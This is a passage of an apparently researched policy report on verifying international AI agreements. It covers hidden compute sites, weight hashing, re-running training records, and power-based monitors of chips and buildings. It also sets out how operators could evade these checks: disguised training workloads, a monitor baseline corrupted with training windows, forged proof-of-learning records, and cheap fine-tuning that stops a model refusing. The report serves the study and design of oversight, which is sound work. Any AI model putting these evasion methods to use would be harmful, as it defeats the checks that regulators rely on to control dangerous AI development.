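Dispersing the chips also creates risks to secrecy. If the 145,000 chips were split among 145 sites of 1,000, each site would draw about 1.4 MW and look from above like any other mid-sized building with air conditioning. But if each site had even a 2 percent chance of exposure, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would be discovered would be about 95 percent. More sites also mean more staff, more deliveries and unusual traffic between ordinary buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods makes such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

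This is plausible for an operation with 145 sites. It is less plausible for one with five, which would be nearly as hard to notice as a single site, while each site would need only a fifth of the power. Anyone who came across one of the sites would also have to recognise what it was, and a rented hall with 1,000 AI chips might belong to a bank or a film studio. MIRI also has a stake in the answer, because the agreement it proposes depends on catching this kind of evasion.

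### When the frontier moves too

Whether a hidden site is dangerous may depend on how much computing power everyone else has. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center in September 2024 was xAI's first Colossus, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A hidden site with the equivalent of 145,000 would have been larger than any known data center. The size of the largest known data center has since doubled about every seven months. It had reached 300,000 H100 equivalents by June 2025 and, if that trend held, would be around 1.6 million by November 2026. The same hidden site would then have less than a tenth of the largest known data center's computing power.

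A tenth is still a lot by most countries' standards. Epoch estimates that Huawei's publicly known data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The AI Futures Project relies on this gap. Its plan accepts that China might hide 1.5 percent of its compute, and has both countries keep improving their declared models under supervision. The hidden project would also improve, but slowly, because it would have few chips for experiments. *Astral Codex Ten* reports the group's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes that the secret researchers do not learn too much from the declared ones, and that the agreement limits algorithmic progress more than compute growth. The group that made the calculation also designed the plan, and says it is uncertain about many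 of the plan's details.

A hidden site can still be dangerous after it falls behind. If it never grows, its share of the world's compute shrinks, so each year it matters less to whether one country overtakes another. But it remains a threat if it can train a model that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. A better model elsewhere may help with defence, but it does not remove that ability.

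If an agreement stopped frontier training, the declared data centers would no longer keep advancing ahead of a hidden one, whose researchers could still discover or read about better training methods. If those methods tripled training efficiency each year, a state that had hidden 5,000 chips at the start, an eighth of what the one-year run requires, would have enough for that run after two years. The site would draw about 7 MW, less than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

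## Checking what a declared data center has run

A state can declare every data center it owns and still lie about what the chips are doing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to work out what inspectors would need to know. Both countries would have to declare every training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and any such run that was undeclared or unmonitored would break the agreement. The aim would be to give each other warning, not to limit the size of models. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with an inventory of chips and ask for managed access if they did not match.

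Daley assumes that both governments want this kind of warning. A government that expected a brief lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give it.

A training run leaves no physical residue like the kind inspectors can swab from the inside of a tank at a chemical plant. The closest thing to a sample is the model's weights in the chips' memory while the run is under way.

### The weights as a sample

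Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to collect this sample. A large model is spread over many chips, each holding part of the weights. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the work and save a copy of that part to the operator's own storage. It would also compute a hash, a short code that changes if any number in the copy changes. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors cannot reconstruct the weights from the hash, but if they later ask for the copy, the operator has to produce one that matches. The timing must be random because an operator who knew it could load harmless weights just beforehand.

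Saved weights can identify a training run because they are millions or billions of numbers that depend on the run's data, settings and random starting point, and another run is very unlikely to produce the same ones. The operator would have to explain each hash with a training transcript. The transcript lists the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and a series of checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved along the way). If the transcript is true, inspectors can use it to add up the compute and see whether the operator should have declared the run.

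Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of chips and their owners. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. An operator who did not want visitors could send the servers to a neutral site, since they are easy to remove.

The number of inspections depends mainly on the share of the world's chips that an illicit run uses. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one. For a run that lasts a year and uses a share *r* of all chips, inspectors who want a 90 percent chance of catching it must examine about

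n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95 × r)

chips a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 40,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips for a year, so inspectors would need to examine only about 1,200. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 790 chips they would need about 62,000, and for one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 79 chips about 620,000. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year. One or two people could therefore watch for the largest of these runs, while the smallest would take about 600, more than twice the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. These figures count only the computing done after a run has passed the legal limit, because earlier snapshots prove nothing. Inspectors can be this confident only about runs that reach at least double the limit.

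The scheme has gaps that more inspectors would not close. Many chips in use lack the necessary security features. A state can take its own chips apart and defeat their protections, although it would probably leave physical damage that an inspector could find. The firmware also has to identify which part of the memory holds weights and distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

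### Re-running parts of the record

An operator could also hand over a false transcript. Shavit proposes that inspectors check it by rerunning short stretches of the training, which are reproducible to within a small error. Inspectors would load one checkpoint, feed in the recorded data in the recorded order, and see whether they arrive close to the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers would make the two runs diverge. The check builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to establish who had trained a model. Inspectors would run it in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks so that the operator's data cannot leak.

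If 1 percent of the segments in the record are false, because the chips were doing something else at the time, the chance that 300 randomly chosen segments are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Inspectors who draw 300 segments therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. That chance depends heavily on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 segments give a 26 percent chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

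One percent of a large data center's computing can exceed the strictest proposed limit on training runs. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and one percent of that is more than three times the limit.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments the inspectors will choose, and that every false segment fails the test. It also assumes that the hidden work is in the segments they sample from. If the operator ran that work on chips missing from the inventory, or during hours that the record lists as idle, inspectors could re-run every segment and find nothing wrong.

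*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on three kinds of small neural network. Some simulated cheats skipped part of the training and filled the gap in the record with copies of earlier material. The checker then re-ran 10 segments of 50 steps each.

| Share of training skipped | Should pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 31–49 percent |
| 30 percent | 3 percent | 2–4 percent |
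| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | None |

The results roughly match the rule, and most of the excess in the top row came from unlucky draws. In one case, though, the checker drew a partly false segment and passed it. The cheat had computed the first 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the permitted error was large enough to hide the rest. Inspectors must allow some error because honest work does not reproduce exactly. Even with this allowance, the full procedure rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for one kind of network and none for the other two.

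The same experiment also tested a less demanding check that used only the statistics reported from each training step. It detected some kinds of tampering but was barely better than chance at telling copied statistics from honestly reported ones. A plausible-looking log is therefore weak evidence unless someone re-runs part of the training it records.

Re-running the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the network again, mostly because the checker first did a complete training run of its own to decide how much error to allow. Inspectors couldn't do that for a frontier model without a second frontier data center, so they would need another way to set the limit. The networks tested had at most 500,000 weights, and a model with 400 billion has at least 800,000 times as many.

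Nguyen and colleagues did not test false records designed to survive re-running. Others have found ways to forge such records against proof-of-learning for less than honest training would cost. A state would be a harder opponent, since it has the true record to work from and might willingly spend more on the forgery than on the run. Shavit suggests making operators log a hash of their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know what weights will result. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models programming and mathematics, because the model's own attempts at a task become its training data.

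Inspectors must also decide when to reveal which segments of a run they will check. If they reveal their choices as the run proceeds, the operator knows after the last one that the rest will go unchecked. If they wait until the end, they may find a violation only when the model is finished and copied, which Daley points out is too late to count as warning. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the operator cannot predict later choices from earlier ones.

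### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running segments can show that declared work took place, but inspectors need something like a material balance to show that no other work did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, calls this compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

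As in a chemical plant, small errors in reported figures can conceal large amounts of undeclared work. An operator whose chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed could report 38 percent and use a twentieth of its capacity for something else. At the site with 100,000 H100s, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Every declared segment would pass the re-running test, because all the declared work is real. Inspectors would notice the difference only if they knew how fast the declared model should train on that equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists this among the problems still to solve.

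Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, combined with re-running
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They designed the layers to be largely independent, so that each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

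A network tap that both sides had vetted could record the traffic between chips, and a trusted computer could compare the record with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing equipment, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed two open problems: making suitable taps, and proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its operator declared.

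Limiting network traffic may be simpler than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the volume of data that ordinary training across groups requires. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The measure suits only sites that have declared no large training runs, and it works better for enforcing high limits on training compute than low ones, because a single group of 128 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

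### Reading the power supply

Training and inference (running a finished model) draw power in different patterns because only training updates the weights. Four studies from 2026 tested whether inspectors could use this difference to find hidden training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training using the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. They then spent five rounds disguising training, for instance by mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult disguises when the classifier had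 not seen that kind before.

An operator who controls the software could also replay old readings from innocent work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cable. On a single Nvidia H200, they told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy. The most effective disguise mixed inference with fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during each update raised the figure to at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

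Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip doing its declared work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a day-long test, it found all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

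The method's reliability depends on the original recording. The monitor used 340 windows of declared work to set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to that recording made the monitor miss all hidden training of one kind, and it raised no extra alarms that would suggest a fault. Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because it still detected ordinary training.

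A site with 100,000 chips would also produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, at one per chip every 8.8 hours. Inspectors would have to ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as should happen during a large training run.

A meter on the whole building avoids some of this. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. An operator could hide training in up to 73 percent of those observations by varying the amount of work in each step as much as possible. Over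 a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of these disguised runs, with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. In small trials, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected. They thought power readings would probably not be enough against a determined state, unless inspectors could see the code for a while. But the chip probes have been tried on only one H200 at a time, and the building meter only on simulated data. In all four studies, the researchers chose the disguises themselves. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the building meter.

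Power readings have a more basic limit in Daley's example, where large training runs are legal if declared. Inspectors learn nothing new when a meter detects training at a site that has declared it. Meters are most useful at sites that claim to do only inference. At sites that declare training, inspectors would still have to re-run segments of it and account for the chip-hours.

### How digital records differ from residues

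A matching hash is more precise than any chemical match because it shows that two files are identical. A signed record can include when a chip saved the file and how much work the run had done by then, whereas traces of sarin in a tank rarely show how much was there or when. Digital evidence also doesn't decay in storage and is easy to copy, so inspectors don't need to divide one small sample among several laboratories.

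Chemical traces can survive without planning, as they did for four years in the soil at Birjinni, but a chip overwrites its weights at every training step, and an operator can wipe a log or shred the disk. If nobody else holds a copy or a hash, inspectors who arrive later may have nothing to examine. Equipment that inspectors already trust therefore has to create the evidence during the run. Under Shavit's proposal, a chip that reports its hashes to a trusted server would stop working after each report until the server acknowledges it. A treaty could also make a missing record a violation in itself, so an operator would gain little by destroying one.

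A signature can also mislead. It proves only that someone used a particular digital key, and a state that extracts the key from a chip can sign whatever it wants. Chemists know roughly how long a nerve agent takes to break down, which helps them spot an implausible sample. A well-forged file has no such physical clues, so inspectors would compare it with something harder to fake, such as the building's power use.

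### What a true record leaves out

Inspectors can learn little about what a model is for, even from a complete and honest transcript. Shavit notes that training a model for a beneficial purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. With a verified transcript, inspectors could use the trusted cluster to check whether the training text included software exploits, or to test the finished model's abilities. But a model that is good at finding security holes can help people repair them or break in, and the training record will be the same either way.

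Nuclear inspectors have solved a problem that looks similar. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement for AI would reveal harmful results in advance. Researchers are trying to read a model's workings directly from its weights, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

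Daley's agreement avoids part of this problem by requiring only warning of large runs, whatever their purpose. Compute is an imperfect guide even for that warning, because a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer before it answers, without a new training run to declare.

### Separating the signal from the secret

All of these checks could expose information that a company or government wants to keep secret. To address this, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Under it, a monitoring system should separate the information inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on.

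Managed access in chemistry has the same purpose, but inspectors may remember whatever the host leaves uncovered. The closest chemical counterpart to filterability is the restricted mode of a mass spectrometer, which reports only treaty-relevant chemicals. A trusted cluster would work in much the same way. The operator would load the real transcript, and a program would compare it with the hashes, re-run the chosen segments, and output only the verdict, so no person would need to read the data. In this respect AI may be easier to inspect than a factory, where inspectors see the layout as they walk through.

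Power probes are harder to filter. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp's own probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. Inspectors could use a much slower probe, which would presumably reveal less. A building meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal less still.

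Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret together. A long series may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how often its chips fail. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, these answers could help a rival estimate when the next model is due. The inspected state must also consider what better AI systems might later infer from the stored data. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

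He expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement will then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and their science could not determine how many inspections would be enough. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Similarly, the 300 segments give a 95 percent chance of detection, but governments would still have to decide whether that is enough.

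### What inspectors could use now

| Method | Stage of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now | Shows where the chips are, not what they run |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now | Depends on what people know and will tell |
| Security features in chips | Partly on the market | Not proven against a state that owns the chips |
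| Re-running segments | Tested on very small networks | Forged records, reinforcement learning |
| Power readings from individual chips | Tested in laboratories | False alarms, new disguises, corrupted recordings |
| Power meter for a whole building | Simulated | No test at a real site |
| Random snapshots of weights | Proposed | Older chips, finding the weights in memory |
| Network taps | Proposed | Interpreting the traffic |
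| Limits on traffic between chips | Proposed, using mostly existing technology | Unsuitable where large training runs are allowed |
| Trusted clusters | Proposed | Both sides must trust the same hardware |

Scher and Thiergart believe governments could start counting chips immediately, and that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. They estimate that one type of secure processor, which would sit beside a chip and check its work, could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research.

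Daley recommends that governments, laboratories and chipmakers begin joint tests before they negotiate, to measure what each method detects and what information it leaks. He cites the example of an international group of seismologists and other experts who developed much of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their work took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

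## Seed cultures, precursors and copied model weights

Even if inspectors could account for every chip-hour in a data center, they would not know where the finished model went, because its weights are a file that the operator can copy as often as it likes. Counting works well for chemical precursors because production uses them up, but it works badly for living cultures, which multiply, and worse still for model weights.

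### What a missing tonne means

In the invented material balance below, the missing amount is the sum of the first two rows minus the sum of the next three. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of each measurement, so the true value lies within that distance of the measured value about two times in three.

| Item | Tonnes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 0.2 |
| Purchases | 180 | 0.9 |
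| Used in declared products | 165 | 1.7 |
| Destroyed | 2 | 0.1 |
| Closing stock | 30 | 0.3 |
| Missing | 3 | 2.0 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2 tonnes. A plant with no theft would appear to have lost 3 tonnes or more about 6 percent of the time. If inspectors accept false alarms at 5 percent of such plants, they would raise the alarm at 3.2 tonnes. A theft would have to reach about 6.4 tonnes for them to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

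That is a lot of precursor to overlook, but the missing amount still limits how much weapons agent the plant could have made. If a tonne of precursor makes at most a tonne of agent, 3 missing tonnes make at most 3 tonnes of agent. Repeating the balance also helps, because a plant that lost 3 tonnes a year for four years would be 12 tonnes short, with a combined error of only about 4 tonnes. The inspectors would have to check the delivery scale first, though, since one that read 1.7 percent high would produce the same shortfall every year.

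### Forty doublings

A single bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about 1.1 trillion bacteria after 40 doublings, or 20 hours, if it has enough food and space. A trillion typical bacteria weigh roughly a gram, and ten more doublings would bring that to about a kilogram.

The size of a starting culture therefore has almost no bearing on how much its owner could produce. If a government destroys 99.9 percent of a culture in front of inspectors and keeps the rest, it can regrow what it lost in ten doublings, which take five hours. A government that destroyed 99.9 percent of its chemical precursor could make only a thousandth as many weapons from what remained.

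Even an honest government can be wrong about what it holds. After smallpox was eradicated, countries agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet. In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the US National Institutes of Health campus found six forgotten vials of it, apparently from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow.

A culture needs growth medium to multiply, so UNSCOM could learn something from Iraq's purchases of it. Inspectors can sometimes measure the supplies that something consumes as it multiplies, even when they cannot count it directly.

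### Copying a trillion weights

The French company Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model has about 1.05 trillion weights, according to the technical documentation cited in menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*.

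At one byte per weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 1.05 terabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending the file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 14 minutes. If one person starts with the file and everyone who has it sends it to one new person in each round, 1,024 people have a copy after ten rounds, which take 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Model weights are in some ways harder to control than a seed stock. Bacteria mutate as they multiply, and a neglected culture dies, but a file on a disk needs no food, and its owner can compare hashes to confirm that a copy is exact. Aum Shinrikyo grew tonnes of bacteria that most likely came from harmless strains, whereas someone who downloads a capable model gets the same model its developer trained.

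Theft of model weights is also harder to notice. A stolen drum of precursor leaves a gap in the accounts, but after someone copies a file the original is still there. The owner has to infer the theft from access logs and network traffic. A developer that keeps its weights private can slow a thief by capping the traffic that leaves its servers, though the cap is useless once a single copy is outside. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes just over nine days to get out, which gives security staff time to notice.

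### Weights that got out

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files only to researchers who applied. Within about a week someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so the number of sources grew as more people downloaded the files. Meta asked websites to take the files down but could not recall the copies.

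In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help identify who leaked a file, but it does not limit further copying.

A more recent case involved a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. In October 2026 intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The Chinese news site DoNews describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Later that month intruders reached the company's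 development machines through an outside cloud provider. Customers could have lost a model even if their own networks were secure.

Insiders are another risk. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. He was charged with intercepting conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

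Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have warned their staff about outsiders seeking secrets. One security consultant told Mint that for every spy caught there are half a dozen more, but this is a guess from someone whose firm sells threat assessments.

Neither of the 2026 cases is known to have exposed a finished model from a leading developer. This is only weak evidence that such models are safe from theft, because a careful thief can copy the weights without removing anything, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it.

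### What it takes to run a copy

Model weights are unusable without chips, just as bacteria do not grow without food. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. How much protection this gives depends on how many chips a copied model needs.

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its weights for each token. The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses four of them plus one that is always active. But different tokens use different experts, so the chips have to keep nearly all the weights in memory. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which holds the weights and leaves a little room for the user's text. The examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight chips, according to news.at, which also mentions a compressed version for newer hardware.

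Eight chips at 1.4 kW each draw about 11 kW, as much as a home charger for an electric car. They can work on many requests at once, so one user would leave them mostly idle. The table uses an assumed combined output of 5,000 tokens a second. This takes less than 7 percent of the chips' peak computing speed, which is realistic because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

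| Use of the model | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 8 | 11 kW |
| A million people, each generating 10,000 tokens a day | 560 | 0.8 MW |
| A million conversations at the same moment, at 30 tokens a second each | 48,000 | 67 MW |

The middle row allows for peak demand of three times the daily average. Demand could easily be much higher, since Mistral reports that its model and its competitors use millions of tokens on a single programming task. A site that serves a million conversations at once would be hard to hide, because it needs more chips than the 40,000 that could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

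Chip controls can therefore limit the scale at which someone uses a copied model, but they can't prevent its use altogether. A government would need a large data center to run hundreds of thousands of automated hackers around the clock, while someone seeking advice on making a pathogen would need only one server, or a share of one.

The user also doesn't need to own the server. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and criminals steal access to them. Fireworks linked its breaches to what security researchers call LLMjacking, in which hackers take over a company's access to AI models and often resell it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. These thieves mostly want to use models that someone else is already running.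 The thefts suggest that computing time is valuable enough to steal, and that a determined buyer can get it without appearing in any register of chip owners.

### A rule on weights or a rule on chips

| Input | What happens to it in use | What a gap in the accounts tells inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Production uses it up | The most agent that someone could have made from it |
| Seed culture | It multiplies if fed | Almost nothing about possible output |
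| Model weights | They stay the same, and copies are exact | Nothing, since copying leaves no gap |
| AI chip | It works for years, then fails | How fast someone could be computing in secret |

A ban on possessing certain weights would have the same weakness as a ban on seed stocks. Inspectors could watch an operator erase a disk, but they could not establish that no other copy existed. They might not recognise a copy even if they found one, because an encrypted file looks like random data. The ban would also come too late for models that are already public, such as Mistral Large 4, which any government could have downloaded since 29 October without telling anyone.

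Mistral's licence illustrates, on a small scale, how hard it is to monitor the use of copied weights. Companies need a separate agreement to sell access to the model. Mistral can sue a company that advertises such a service without one, but it is unlikely to notice someone running the model in private. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point about misuse. Anthropic could discover that people were using its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons work, and ban their accounts, partly because the models run on systems it oversees. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor in the same way what people do with it on their own machines.

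A rule on model weights is more useful before the weights leave the developer. The agreement on smallpox made sense because it left the virus in two known laboratories that outsiders could visit. A treaty could require developers to keep the weights of their most dangerous models at a few declared sites, cap outgoing traffic and log every access. Inspectors could check these precautions, but they couldn't confirm that no one had copied the weights earlier. The rule would conflict with publishing the weights of such models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

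A rule on chips is closer to precursor control. Chips are easier to account for than precursors in one respect, because inspectors can count them by serial number instead of weighing them, so owners can't blame a shortfall on measurement error. The accounts can still be wrong if owners lie about where their chips are or smugglers move them.

But a chip can be reused, like a fermenter, whereas a precursor is used up. A tonne of missing precursor makes one batch of agent. Eight missing chips could run Mistral Large 4 for five years and, at 5,000 tokens a second, produce nearly 800 billion tokens. The number of chips missing from the accounts therefore limits how fast someone can work in secret, but not how much they can eventually do.

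The gap inspectors can tolerate also depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A search that missed 300,000 chips, as in the optimistic estimate for Plan A, would leave enough to run 37,500 copies of Mistral Large 4, which could support more than six million conversations at once. To rule out even one hidden copy, inspectors would have to account for all but seven of the world's chips and know what everyone who rented the others was running on them.

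## Modifying a released model on little hardware

Eight chips can run a copied model, and changing it may take only a few more. To a treaty inspector, this part of AI development looks most like laboratory biology, because the work starts from something easily copied and needs no special building. How close the resemblance is depends on how large a change someone wants to make to the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the main phase of training "pre-training" and the later refinement "post-training". Anyone who has a model's weights can continue its post-training.

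Besides fine-tuning a model on new examples, someone modifying it can use reinforcement learning (RL), which requires tasks and a way to score the model's attempts at them. For example, the model might attempt a programming task 16 times while a program tests each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Another method, distillation, trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. It requires the teacher's answers but not its weights.

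### What a small job takes

Fine-tuning a model on a billion tokens of new text takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if the model uses 49 billion weights for each token, by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10⁹). That is less than a millionth of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A billion tokens is also very little text compared with the more than 32 trillion on which the Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 models, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*.

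At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the job takes about 200 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that costs $600, compared with $1.6 million for Project Bacchus. The job uses about as much electricity as an average American home does in ten days.

Memory is a tighter limit than speed. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion weights for each token, but training all 1.05 trillion, at 16 bytes per weight, takes 17 terabytes of memory, or 15 servers with eight H200 chips each. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The original weights still nearly fill one eight-chip server, so the training needs at least two. Two servers would take about 13 hours and draw 22 kW.

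RL takes more computation per token because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 operations per weight for each token the model writes, instead of 6. The chips also run less efficiently in RL. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training and fine-tuning. At 10 percent, RL on a billion tokens would take about 1,100 chip-hours, or almost three days on two servers. Epoch's range also suggests that 200 chip-hours is optimistic for the fine-tuning job, which would take about 540 at 15 percent of peak speed. Most people also need several attempts, but even ten failed ones would not require a data center.

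The work would not look unusual either. Thousands of companies adapt models to their own documents and customers, many of them on rented chips. Rented chips can support even a very large modification. The software company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor used a reinforcement learning service run by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

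The answer to Mahley's question about undeclared sites is therefore that an inspector who found two undeclared AI servers in an office basement would have no reason to suspect anything. Most verification proposals don't cover work on this scale. Baker and colleagues limit *Verifying International Agreements on AI* to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but say that agreements may later have to cover post-training too.

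### Redirecting an ability and adding one

The fact that these jobs need little computing matters more because they can make a model more dangerous. A modification can redirect an ability the model already has, for example by making it answer in a certain format, apply its knowledge to a new subject, or stop refusing requests. It can also add an ability the model lacked. These effects are easy to confuse, but redirecting an ability often takes little computing, while adding one may take more.

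Researchers try to separate the two by letting a model attempt each problem many times. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

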